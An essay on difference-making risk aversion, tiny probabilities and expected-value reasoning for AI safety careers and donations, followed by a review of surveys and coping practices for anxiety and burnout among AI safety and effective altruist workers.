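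In a talk about the paper, Greaves applied this to careers. An animal lover could work in a shelter, or take a job in a bank and donate enough for the shelter to hire three people. The bank job does more for the animals, though the banker never meets them.

Even wanting more counterfactual impact can be odd. In the paper's example, Jon plans to help after a landslide. If the disaster is severe, his help will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, his help will save two and one will still die. If he simply wants the biggest possible impact, he should hope for a severe disaster. People don't think this way about their own health. If one disease would take 20 years off Jon's life, or 14 with treatment, and another would take three years, or one with treatment, he would not feel luckier to have the first just because its treatment saved more years.

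Jon's hope does no harm, because he can't affect the landslide. Someone who gave up a PhD to prepare for early AI may likewise half hope it comes early, so that the sacrifice will have been worth it. The hope won't change the date, but it could bias how they read the next forecast.

### A sure effect or a better world

The more serious problems come from uncertainty. Someone who prefers a guaranteed $100 to a coin flip between $50 and $150 is risk-averse about money. Difference-making risk aversion is the same attitude towards one's own effect on the world.

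In one of the paper's examples, Mustafa has $1,000 to give and is choosing between a bed-net charity and a deworming charity. He thinks that each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run, and that the nets are slightly better on average. Splitting the money cuts the chance that he achieves nothing from 50% to about 25%, if the two charities' failures are independent. But it barely changes the risk to the people he wants to help, because other donors already give millions to both charities.

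Being cautious about how the world turns out is different from wanting to make the difference oneself, and can lead to the opposite choice. Someone who particularly wants to avoid the worst futures may give more to prevent a catastrophe, even though the gift will almost certainly change nothing. Greaves and colleagues note that this kind of caution can favour either choice.

The "Swap and sweeten" example shows how the two attitudes conflict. An agent must choose A or B before a fair coin is flipped. The numbers measure how good the world is, and *x* is positive.

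| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if the agent does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World if the agent chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| World if the agent chooses B | 10 | 20 + *x* |
| Agent's own effect with A | 10 | 10 |
| Agent's own effect with B | 0 | 20 + *x* |

Suppose the world's total value without your help is equally likely to be 0 or 10. Option A adds 10 in either case. Option B adds nothing if the total would have been 10, and more than 20 if it would have been 0. Someone who cares only about how good the world ends up should choose B, because both options give an even chance of a total of 10, and otherwise A gives 20 while B gives more than 20.

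The general principle is stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching at least one. In the talk, Greaves gave the example of an option with equal chances of saving nobody, five people or ten, which is dominated by the same option with the five changed to six. Greaves and colleagues argue that a purely benevolent person would never choose a dominated option, and A is dominated however small *x* is.

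How large *x* can get before the agent switches to B depends on how cautious the agent is. A standard way to represent caution is to value an effect at its square root, so that doubling the effect less than doubles its value. The agent then values A at √10 and B at ½√(20 + *x*). It prefers A when √10 > ½√(20 + *x*), which simplifies to 40 > 20 + *x*, or *x* < 20. The 2022 working paper gives the limit as 2.5, which is an arithmetic error. When *x* is 19, the agent still chooses A, even though B improves the world by 19.5 on average and A by 10.

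B's advantage comes from helping only when the world would otherwise be in a bad state, as insurance does. Much AI safety work is like this. It may achieve a lot if AI turns out to be dangerous, but it achieves little if AI turns out to be easy to control, in which case the world is fine anyway. Someone who wants to be sure of having an effect will therefore undervalue this work.

When the coin flip is independent of how well the rest of the world is going, the sure option is easier to defend. If the value of the rest of the world is known, a flip between 0 and 30 does not dominate a sure 10, because the sure option has a better chance of adding at least 10. But Tarsney (2018) showed in *Exceeding Expectations* that enough uncertainty about everything else can make the gamble dominant. Suppose the value of everything else typically differs from its midpoint by about 100, and larger differences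 become steadily rarer. The chance that the total is at least 10 above that midpoint is then 50% with the sure option and 52% with the flip, and the flip also does better at every other level. If the typical difference were only 10, the flip would no longer dominate. One person's effect is usually tiny compared with the uncertainty about the whole world, so an option that makes the agent more certain of doing some good is rarely much safer for the world.

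### Two cautious people

In another of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives for certain but does harm equivalent to losing *x* lives. The risky one saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects depend on the same event in opposite ways, so if both people take the risky option, exactly one project succeeds.

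If both choose the safe project, they save four lives but do 2*x* of harm, whereas if both choose the risky one, they save four lives and do no harm. The second result is better whatever happens, but if *x* is small enough, two people who are cautious about their own effects will both choose the safe project. Under the square-root rule, each prefers it when √(2 − *x*) > ½√4, which is true when *x* is below 1. If *x* is 0.9, they achieve the equivalent of saving 2.2 lives when they could have saved four for certain.

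Greaves admitted in the talk that a critic might deny that this shows a lack of benevolence, since neither person can change both choices. But if Rio alone switches, the expected total rises from 2.2 to 3.1. He only has to accept an even chance that the successful project is Renzo's.

Well-meaning people can also fail together for ordinary reasons. Two friends who want to have lunch together may go to different restaurants because each guessed wrong about where the other would go. Greaves and colleagues attribute that failure to a false belief, whereas Rio and Renzo can know everything about each other's plans and still end up with the worse result. Greaves and colleagues concede that this argument is not conclusive, but the argument from stochastic dominance does not depend on it.

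They also mention that Rio and Renzo could avoid this problem by being cautious about the difference they make together, in which case both would choose the risky project. But it is hard to say why the group should include only two people. If it grows to include everyone working on a problem, and then everyone, caution about "our" effect becomes caution about how the world goes. Two AI safety researchers whose methods rest on opposite assumptions are in much the same position as Rio and Renzo. Each will probably see their own work as a gamble, though the two projects together may be a fairly safe bet.

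Some people dislike AI safety work for the related reason that nobody knows the odds. The paper illustrates this with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 in an unknown mix. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if hers is red. A win saves ten lives with the known urn and slightly more with the unknown one. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, so together they are certain to save slightly more than ten lives. If both avoid it because they dislike unclear odds, they are certain to save only ten. Greaves thought a dislike of unclear odds about one's own effect might be easier to defend than a dislike of risk, because it needn't lead anyone to choose a dominated option.

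### A small share of a large effort

Most people who worry about making a difference expect to be one of thousands working on a problem, so their individual chance of doing so is far smaller than a coin flip. Suppose 5,000 people, over their whole careers, reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone from 10% to 7%. On average, each of them has about one chance in 167,000 of making the difference, and saves 48,000 lives in expectation.

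The next recruit adds less than the average recruit. If doubling the number of people achieves 23% more, as in Cook and Corlouer's model of research spending, one more person adds about 30% of the average, or 14,400 lives. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, that might fall by 90%, to 1,440 lives. The recruit's chance of being decisive is then about one in 5.6 million.

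Someone in an ordinary job who gave $40,000 a year for 30 years to health programmes that save a life for about $10,000 would save 120 lives. On these figures, the AI career would save 12 times as many lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly save none. The two would be equal in expectation if the recruit's chance of being decisive were one in 67 million.

In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1981) applied the same reasoning to voting. Suppose one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better result would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The vote is then worth $3,000 to the country in expectation, though it will almost certainly change nothing.

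One reason the expected value can still be small is that the group may have no chance of changing the outcome. If the field is certainly far short of the work it needs, or has certainly done enough already, another recruit adds nothing. A recruit has a small chance of being decisive only because nobody knows how much work is enough.

The other is that the work may do harm. If it has a 51% chance of lowering the risk and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected value falls by a factor of 50. The recruit's 1,440 lives become 29, which makes the health donations better. People who expect to have a tiny effect should therefore think harder about whether it would be good than about its size.

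### When to ignore a small chance

Some philosophers would ignore the recruit's chance altogether. Bradley Monton has defended treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, an idea that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The threshold matters a lot because the chances in arguments about AI vary enormously.

| Who or what is decisive | Chance |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 people together | 3 in 100 |
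| The average member of the group | 1 in 167,000 |
| The next recruit, if easily replaced | 1 in 5.6 million |
| A $40,000 gift to AI safety | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| A $1,000 gift in an example from Greaves and colleagues | 1 in a trillion trillion |

The figure for the $40,000 gift uses an estimate, from a summary of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly cut the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000. At that rate, a $1,000 gift has a one in 100 billion chance of preventing extinction, ten trillion times the chance in the paper's example. So the example is a fair test of a theory of choice, but it gives a misleading picture of a real donor's chances.

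A rule of ignoring chances below one in a million would exclude the easily replaced recruit. It would also exclude wearing a seat belt on one short drive, which has perhaps one chance in ten million of saving the driver's life. Kokotajlo (2018) argued in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a rule that dismisses projects to protect the long-term future without also dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he thought it naive to claim that even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction should come before everything else.

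The seat belt comparison leaves out that fastening a belt takes two seconds, while a career takes 40 years. But someone who treated the chance as exactly zero would have no reason to spend even the two seconds. The natural reply is that the rule should apply to a lifetime of driving, over which the chance becomes substantial. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends a similar step, combining neighbouring outcomes before ignoring any, for cases where outcomes are so finely divided that each has a probability of zero. But if people may add up thousands of drives before applying the rule, it is hard to see why they may not add up the work of 5,000 colleagues.

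Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for protecting the far future. One version of the rule ignores only the most extreme good and bad outcomes, and extinction is much too likely to count as one if its probability is 10%. Kosonen also points out that a group can have a real chance of preventing extinction even if each member's own chance is negligible. If every member ignored their own chance, nobody would do the work, and the group would fail much as Rio and Renzo do.

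A commenter on the summary objected that a person can't choose what the group does, so the group's chance shouldn't count for someone who judges each act by its own consequences. Someone could get round this by following whatever rule would have the best results if everyone followed it, or by treating their own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose, but both approaches are controversial. A person who accepts neither, and ignores chances below one in a million, can turn down the AI career without being inconsistent.

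Every rule for handling small chances has an unattractive consequence. *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares saving one person for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000, which saves ten on average. Many people would accept the second option, and would also accept any trade that lowers the chance of success by a hundredth of its current value and doubles the number of people saved. After about 1,375 such trades, they would have given up a certain rescue for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number of people.

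*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) shows that every theory must do one of three things: accept bets like that however small the chance becomes, refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that A is better than C when A is better than B and B is better than C. This is a good reason to distrust extreme conclusions in either direction. The careers in the example are much less extreme, because they involve odds of one in a few million and a benefit to no more people than are alive today.

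Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that ordinary gambles look safer when we think about many decisions at once. Suppose someone chooses 500 times between saving one person and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Always playing safe saves 500 people, while always gambling has a better than 99% chance of saving more, because a single success saves 1,000. Zhao thinks all but the most risk-averse people would therefore want to maximise expected value every time. This argument works well for someone funding hundreds of unrelated projects, but less well for extinction, which either happens or doesn't. In the invented case, even the whole group of 5,000 has only a 3% chance of making the difference, and adding more people wouldn't turn that into a series of separate bets.

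### Wanting one's own life to mean something

Many people still prefer the surer effect after hearing these arguments. Greaves and colleagues suggest that these people may want a meaningful life. A donor who has saved hundreds of children from malaria has done something significant. If the same money goes to preventing extinction and changes nothing, the donor has given up comforts and, in one clear sense, got nothing for it. Greaves and colleagues cite Monton, who argued for this reason that it isn't rational for an altruist to maximise expected value when the chance of success is tiny.

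The best-known account of meaning along these lines comes from the American philosopher Susan Wolf. *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) argues that a life is meaningful when a person is actively engaged with things they love and that are worth loving. Meaning in this sense is different from happiness and duty, and gives people reasons of its own. Wolf's earlier essay *Happiness and Meaning* (1997) describes a scientist whose life's work becomes useless when someone else announces the same breakthrough a few weeks earlier. If such a life has lost some of its meaning, then it matters whether one's own work succeeds, and it is not foolish to care about that. An AI safety researcher who expects AI to finish the same project sooner is in a similar position.

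Bernard Williams gives a different reason to care about one's own part in events. In a 1973 critique of utilitarianism, he describes George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but badly needs work. George is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only outcomes count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored each person's special responsibility for what they themselves do. People who consider joining an AI company to make it slightly safer face a similar choice.

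Greaves and colleagues compare difference-making with another of Williams's cases, in which Jim can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. Most philosophers think Jim should shoot, but many accept that he has a strong moral reason not to. Greaves and colleagues think the wish to be the one who makes a difference has less support than Jim's reason not to shoot, because people usually regard that wish as a form of benevolence. If someone seeks meaning through benevolence and learns that a preference works against it, it seems incoherent to keep seeking meaning by acting on that preference.

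That reply is strong against a donor who only wants the world to go well, but weaker against one who also wants to have made a difference personally. A donor may have both motives, much as most generous people spend some of their money on holidays. Greaves and colleagues leave room for this, since they don't claim that benevolence is all that matters morally. Their objection applies to people who regard the wish to make a difference personally as part of their benevolence.

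Another possible defence of caution is that people judge by results, but praise after the event is a poor guide to choosing beforehand. If two people drive home equally drunk and one kills a child, most of us blame that driver more, although the other was only luckier. In the same way, people admire the researcher whose idea worked more than the one whose equally good idea didn't. When choosing, though, neither researcher knows whose idea will work.

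People who are cautious about their own effect also need a baseline to measure it against, and they usually choose doing nothing, which biases them towards inaction. Suppose a policy paper has a 52% chance of speeding up a good law and a 48% chance of delaying it by the same amount. Someone who dislikes causing harm more than they like doing good may decide not to publish, although publishing would bring the law slightly sooner on average. For careers, it isn't clear what doing nothing would be. The hospital finance director might find a new job risky compared with staying at the hospital but worthwhile compared with retiring.

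On Wolf's account, a person can also find meaning in being actively engaged in something that thousands of people do together. Someone can therefore want a meaningful life without wanting a guaranteed effect of their own, though that may not comfort a person who is worried about this.

People who still want to be sure of having helped someone can estimate how many fewer lives they would save as a result. If bed nets save a life for every $10,000, a $40,000 donation to nets would save four people. By the estimate in the summary of Kosonen's work, the same donation to AI safety would save 3.2 people alive today in expectation, so a donor who counts only people alive today loses nothing by giving to nets. If AI safety spending is ten times as effective as that, giving the whole sum to AI safety would save 32 people in expectation, and splitting it evenly with nets would save 18. A donor who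 split the money to be sure of having helped someone would then save 14 fewer people in expectation, and that loss would fall on others.

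## Anxiety about whether one's work will matter

People can accept that a small contribution to a large effort is worthwhile and still worry about whether their work matters. In June 2026, Luisa Rodriguez, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, told Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website ClearerThinking.org, that she feels guilty when she rests. She knows that a few extra hours of work this week won't decide humanity's future. She thinks the guilt comes partly from a wish to be special, which she was embarrassed to admit.

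### Four worries

The first worry is that there is too little time. Rodriguez said that an afternoon of board games can feel like time taken from preventing a catastrophe, and that some people in her field are delaying having children because the next few years may matter so much. In *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, Hazell (2026) describes "biting my nails, whitening my knuckles" as the world seems ever more determined to build the thing he fears.

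Another worry is that AI will do the work better. A student may wonder why they should spend five years on a thesis that an AI agent could write in 2030. People can also fear that their contribution is too small, often because they compare it with other people's. One essay describes a hypothetical donor who has just given $10,000, and calculates that giving that much every day for 30 years would add up to 1% of what the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz has given.

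The last worry is having chosen wrongly. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) draws on a summer its writer spent at Constellation, an office that many AI safety organisations share. People there weigh personal fit, status, pay and counterfactual impact until a career decision feels like "a referendum on whether you're doing enough with your life". Rodriguez also fears the opposite, that she and her colleagues are mistaken about AI and are wasting their careers.

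News that eases one worry can make another worse. If forecasters moved their dates back to 2045, a student who had turned down a PhD would worry less about time and more about having made the wrong choice. It helps to know which worry one has before looking for reassurance. A new forecast is useful for worry about time, but it can't show how someone's life would have gone in another job.

### What surveys have measured

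The closest thing to a study of AI safety workers is a survey that Greenberg's team ran among people working on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. Rodriguez (2026) puts the sample at about 80, though between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The median respondent ticked six items on a list of psychological difficulties.

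| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death (their own or others') | 22% |

About half (52%) said these difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression, so most were under strain but still functioning.

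With 80 respondents, a result of 54% is compatible with about 43% to 65% in the wider group, even if the sample were random. So the order of impostor feelings, burnout, guilt and anxiety means little. The sample wasn't random, because people with difficulties have more reason to answer a survey about them. Hazell assumed that the AI safety workers among the respondents looked similar to the rest, but said he hadn't checked.

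It is also unclear how much of the distress comes from thinking about catastrophe. A commenter on Hazell's post used an AI model to find comparable figures for early-career academics, which were similar. For example, 51% of the academics had considered leaving because of their mental health. The comparison is only suggestive, since the surveys asked different questions. Another commenter objected that academics have worse pay and less security, and the first replied that many newcomers to AI safety also move from one short contract to the next. In one group of 18 MATS fellows, 17% were unemployed five months after their extension ended. If insecure work is the main cause, longer contracts would help more than better arguments about impact.

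Effective altruists have been surveying their own mental health for longer. *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* (2019) had 303 respondents, who had lost 1,758 hours of work to mental illness in two weeks, or nearly six hours each on average. Respondents who were more involved in the community tended to have better mental health, but this could have been due to chance. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* had 352 responses and found that depression and anxiety were the most common problems. Its purpose was to learn about people who were struggling, so it can't show how common those problems are among effective altruists.

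Jennings and Grossmann (2023), in *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results*, reported an average life satisfaction of 6.6 out of 10 among about 187 people, compared with 7.3 across the European Union in 2018. They warned that they had advertised the survey heavily to people interested in mental health, which probably lowered the average. The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism reported in *Positive effects of EA on mental health* that most respondents to the more representative 2022 EA Survey said effective altruism had been neutral or good for their mental health. But people whom the community had harmed were more likely to have left before the survey, and the team knew of no comparison with similar people outside the community.

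Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health programmes for effective altruists, closed a new survey in March 2026 and planned to publish the results that spring, but they don't appear to be public yet.

Surveys of other workers come closer to measuring the worry that AI will do the work better. Lenny's Newsletter (2026) found that 77% of the tech workers it surveyed had at least one positive and one negative emotion about AI, and that designers and researchers were the most afraid of losing their jobs. Fair Play Talks reports that 69% of 1,000 employees at American companies surveyed by Modern Health expected AI to cause layoffs where they work. Modern Health sells mental health services to employers, and people can expect layoffs without being distressed about them.

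None of these surveys separates the four worries, and none follows the same people before and after they start working on AI risk. There seems to be no survey of AI safety workers alone. The writer who spent the summer at Constellation planned to start interviewing people in the field this autumn, along with their families and old friends where possible. About twenty interviews could show what kinds of strain exist, but not how common they are.

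### Impact obsession

The fullest account of this distress is *Impact obsession*, by David Althaus and Ewelina Tur, a therapist with many effective altruist clients. It describes people whose self-worth depends on how much good they think they are doing. They can't enjoy hobbies because hobbies don't save anyone, and they push on when exhausted because they mistake exhaustion for laziness. Success brings little relief. For example, someone who gets a job on an important problem after years of trying then starts comparing themselves with the top tenth of the field.

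Althaus and Tur suggest several causes. Effective altruists mix with unusually talented people and believe that the best of them do thousands of times more good than the median person, which makes ordinary work seem negligible. The community also encourages ambition. Beliefs about the present, such as short AI timelines, can add to the pressure. Finally, the obsession rests on an argument the person accepts. A footballer who keeps losing can find another career, but someone convinced that they ought to do the most good can't give up that conviction as easily.

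Althaus and Tur don't think caring intensely about impact is always harmful. People who care in a healthy way are glad of each bit of good they do and adjust goals that prove unrealistic. In the unhealthy form, people mainly want to escape feeling worthless or guilty. They think this form strongly resembles clinical perfectionism, in which people judge their worth by whether they meet demanding standards, despite the harm this does. But perfectionists often waste time polishing unimportant tasks, while many impact-obsessed people are good at setting priorities.

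The account rests on the experience of its authors and Tur's clients. That is good evidence that the pattern exists, and many effective altruists will recognise it. But a therapist mostly meets people who want help, so this evidence can't show how common the pattern is. It also can't show whether effective altruism produces the pattern or attracts people who already had it. *Impact obsession* has no questionnaire or scoring system, but researchers could develop one from its list of signs. They could give it to people when they join a university effective altruism group and again two years later, along with students who joined other societies. If both groups' scores rose equally, the usual pressures of early adulthood would explain the rise better than effective altruism would.

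### Comfort and pressure from expected impact

Thinking about expected impact can ease some of the four worries. A student who weighs the odds, takes the PhD and then sees AI arrive in 2029 has lost a reasonable bet, as Ord would have if his book had come out too late.

Thinking about what the whole group achieves can also ease this worry. Althaus and Tur compare a world with a million committed effective altruists to one with a hundred. Each person probably matters less in the first, but anyone who wants the world to go well should prefer it. By the same reasoning, a rejection letter is mildly good news, because it suggests that the employer found someone better. They say this half-jokingly, but thinking about it can also help people notice that they want to be the one who helps. A commenter on Hazell's post, who has handled safety problems in another industry, remembered feeling less alone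 once people from different companies met regularly to work on them together.

Rodriguez uses a similar method against hopelessness. She pictures some futures in which disaster can't be avoided, some in which AI was never dangerous, and some in which people's work changes the result. She can help only in the third kind, so she acts as if she is in one of those and lets herself be sad about the first. Greenberg added that anyone certain of doom is overconfident.

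The same reasoning can also lead people to count the lives they could have saved during an evening off. In the example of 5,000 people working on AI risk, the next recruit saved an expected 1,440 lives over a career. That is one life for every 56 hours of an 80,000-hour career, so three hours at dinner with friends seems to mean about a twentieth of a life not saved. One person in Greenberg's survey wrote that because the need is unlimited, "'I did enough today' almost never arrives."

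In the dinner calculation, a tired hour at nine in the evening is worth as much as an average one. Althaus and Tur think that many people can do their most demanding work for only about four hours a day, and often fill the rest with easier tasks to feel hard-working. If so, missing an evening of work loses much less than a twentieth of a life, and may lose nothing if the person works better the next day. But some evenings could be productive. People who take those off are putting some value on their own lives and friendships, and expected-impact reasoning can't determine how much they should value them.

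Greenberg's main argument for rest is that working flat out defeats its own purpose, just as an athlete who never recovers gets injured. The argument is weaker for people with very short timelines. If one person works 60 hours a week and burns out of the field after three years, while another works 45 hours a week indefinitely, they will have done the same amount of work after four years. If transformative AI arrives sooner than that, the first person will have done more, but if it takes ten years, the second will have done two and a half times as much. Ord's forecast implies a more than 80% chance that the steady worker does more. Someone sure that transformative AI will arrive in 2028 would have to justify rest by the lower value of tired hours, or by the importance of other parts of their life.

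### Does doing one's part reduce stress?

Todd told 80,000 Hours in May that "even on a selfish level" he feels a bit less stressed when he has worked out what he can do and is doing his best. Some people in Greenberg's survey also said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, and a couple complained that the survey gave them no way to report that the work had improved their mental health.

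But these are people's own recollections, and the survey left out anyone who had found the work unbearable and quit. The 54% who reported anxiety and the 59% who reported burnout were already contributing. One resident at Constellation arrived well connected and ready to change their life for AI safety, but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. Long hours didn't seem to be the only cause, since colleagues talked about AI over lunch and housemates talked about it at home.

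Psychologists have studied a similar question about climate change. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and found that 59% were very or extremely worried about the climate. More than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. *Climate change anxiety and mental health*, a 2022 study of 284 students aged 18 to 35 by Sarah Schwartz and colleagues, found that students whose climate anxiety interfered more with their thoughts and emotions had more symptoms of depression. The link was weaker among those who took part in collective action, such as campaigning with others, but individual action, such as cutting one's own emissions, made no clear difference. Some students wrote that their own actions seemed insignificant beside the size of the problem, which is nearly identical to the third worry.

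This fits Todd's remark only in part. Schwartz and colleagues found a benefit for depression, while Todd was talking about stress. They also questioned students only once, so the link may exist because people who are coping better are more likely to join campaigns. If collective action does help, being with other people may matter more than contributing. A researcher living alone on a six-month grant might then get little relief from useful work, while a volunteer in a local campaign might get a good deal. But climate campaigners usually go home to other jobs and subjects, which the resident at Constellation couldn't do.

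There is better evidence that activity relieves depression. Greenberg described behavioural activation, a well-tested treatment in which patients list things they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one, then do them and compare. They usually enjoy them more than they expected, and they begin to withdraw less. The activity doesn't have to be important. Seeing friends or going for a walk can work, so someone depressed about AI doesn't need to change career to feel better, and taking a demanding job for that reason would be risky.

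Comparing MATS's successful and waiting-listed applicants could also test Todd's remark, if MATS asked both groups about their anxiety before announcing its decisions and again six and twelve months later. If the fellows were less anxious than the waiting-listed applicants after a year, once the latter's disappointment had faded, that would suggest that doing one's part relieves anxiety.

### Therapy for not knowing

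Much of the distress comes from uncertainty, which no forecast will soon remove. Some people find uncertainty itself hard to bear, even when the feared event is unlikely, a tendency psychologists call "intolerance of uncertainty". It is common in people with generalised anxiety disorder, who worry excessively about many things for months.

In 2000, Robert Ladouceur, Michel Dugas and colleagues tested a therapy for generalized anxiety disorder that targets intolerance of uncertainty. They randomly assigned 26 patients to start treatment immediately or wait. After treatment, 20 of the 26 no longer met the criteria for the disorder, and the gains lasted for at least a year. In a later trial by Dugas and colleagues with 65 adults, the therapy was clearly better than waiting but only marginally better than relaxation training. The therapy seems to work, but it is less certain that its focus on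 uncertainty is the reason.

The treatment in these trials may suit people worried about AI better than ordinary therapy for anxiety, which often asks patients to weigh the evidence for their fear. Greenberg thinks weighing the evidence is unhelpful for people who have already studied AI risk and concluded that it is serious. Learning to live without an answer doesn't require them to think the danger is small. But the trials treated people with a disorder that few of Greenberg's respondents seemed to have, and most patients worried about everyday matters. There doesn't seem to have been a trial with people whose main worry is AI.

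The closest programme is the CBT Lab, a 12-week course in cognitive behavioural therapy that Rethink Wellbeing runs for effective altruists. In results published by Rethink Wellbeing, participants reported a fall of about 20–30% in symptoms of depression and anxiety, and gains equivalent to about eight extra hours of work a week. People tend to sign up when they feel worst, so some would have improved without the course. Over 150 people have taken part, so Rethink Wellbeing could probably recruit enough people to compare participants with a waiting-list group.

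### Practices and where they come from

A fixed review date is probably the most useful practice for people who fear they have chosen wrongly. Todd suggests taking the best offer you get and reassessing after one or two years. The student could write down in December 2026 why they chose the PhD or the job and what would change their mind, then leave the question alone until December 2027. They wouldn't reconsider because of a new forecast in March unless it met the conditions they had written down.

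Set hours help most with the feeling that there is too little time. *Guilt that doesn't track performance* argues that if someone feels just as guilty after a full day of important work, the guilt isn't a measure of how much they did, and working more won't remove it. Since work on such large problems has no natural stopping point, the essay recommends creating some, such as limited hours, defined projects and small rituals that mark an ending. Althaus and Tur add that people should commit to rest properly, because someone who plays a video game while thinking they ought to be working neither works nor rests.

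A set limit on giving works the same way. Members of Giving What We Can usually pledge 10% of their income, which lets them stop asking whether each purchase should have been a donation. Short timelines can raise such a limit, as Kaufman's increase from about half to 81% shows. The donor could decide on this year's $40,000 in January and write down a sum that the household will keep however the forecasts change.

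Todd also advises people to concentrate on what they can change and accept the rest, an idea Althaus and Tur trace to the Stoics. For Greenberg, this includes limiting the news. He subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day, and suggests that people who need to follow AI closely choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. He has a friend who is afraid of flying and flies only after checking that the weather is perfect, so the friend never learns that flying is safe without all that checking. Someone who reads every post about a new model may be prolonging their fear in the same way. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of such checks reveal no new danger.

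For specific fears, Althaus and Tur recommend imagining the bad outcome in detail until the anxiety falls, and then planning for it. The hospital finance director might picture losing the new job after six months, telling the family, and applying to other hospitals. The director could then plan for this, perhaps by calling the old employer to ask about returning. Althaus and Tur advise against the technique for more extreme fears, such as futures full of suffering, because it can backfire. A milder alternative is to postpone worrying until a set time later in the day.

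These habits are for people who are strained but coping. *Impact obsession* describes extreme cases in which people come to think their lives are worthless because they have achieved so little, and consider suicide. Anyone in that state needs a doctor or a crisis line that day, and can leave the question of their impact until they are well.
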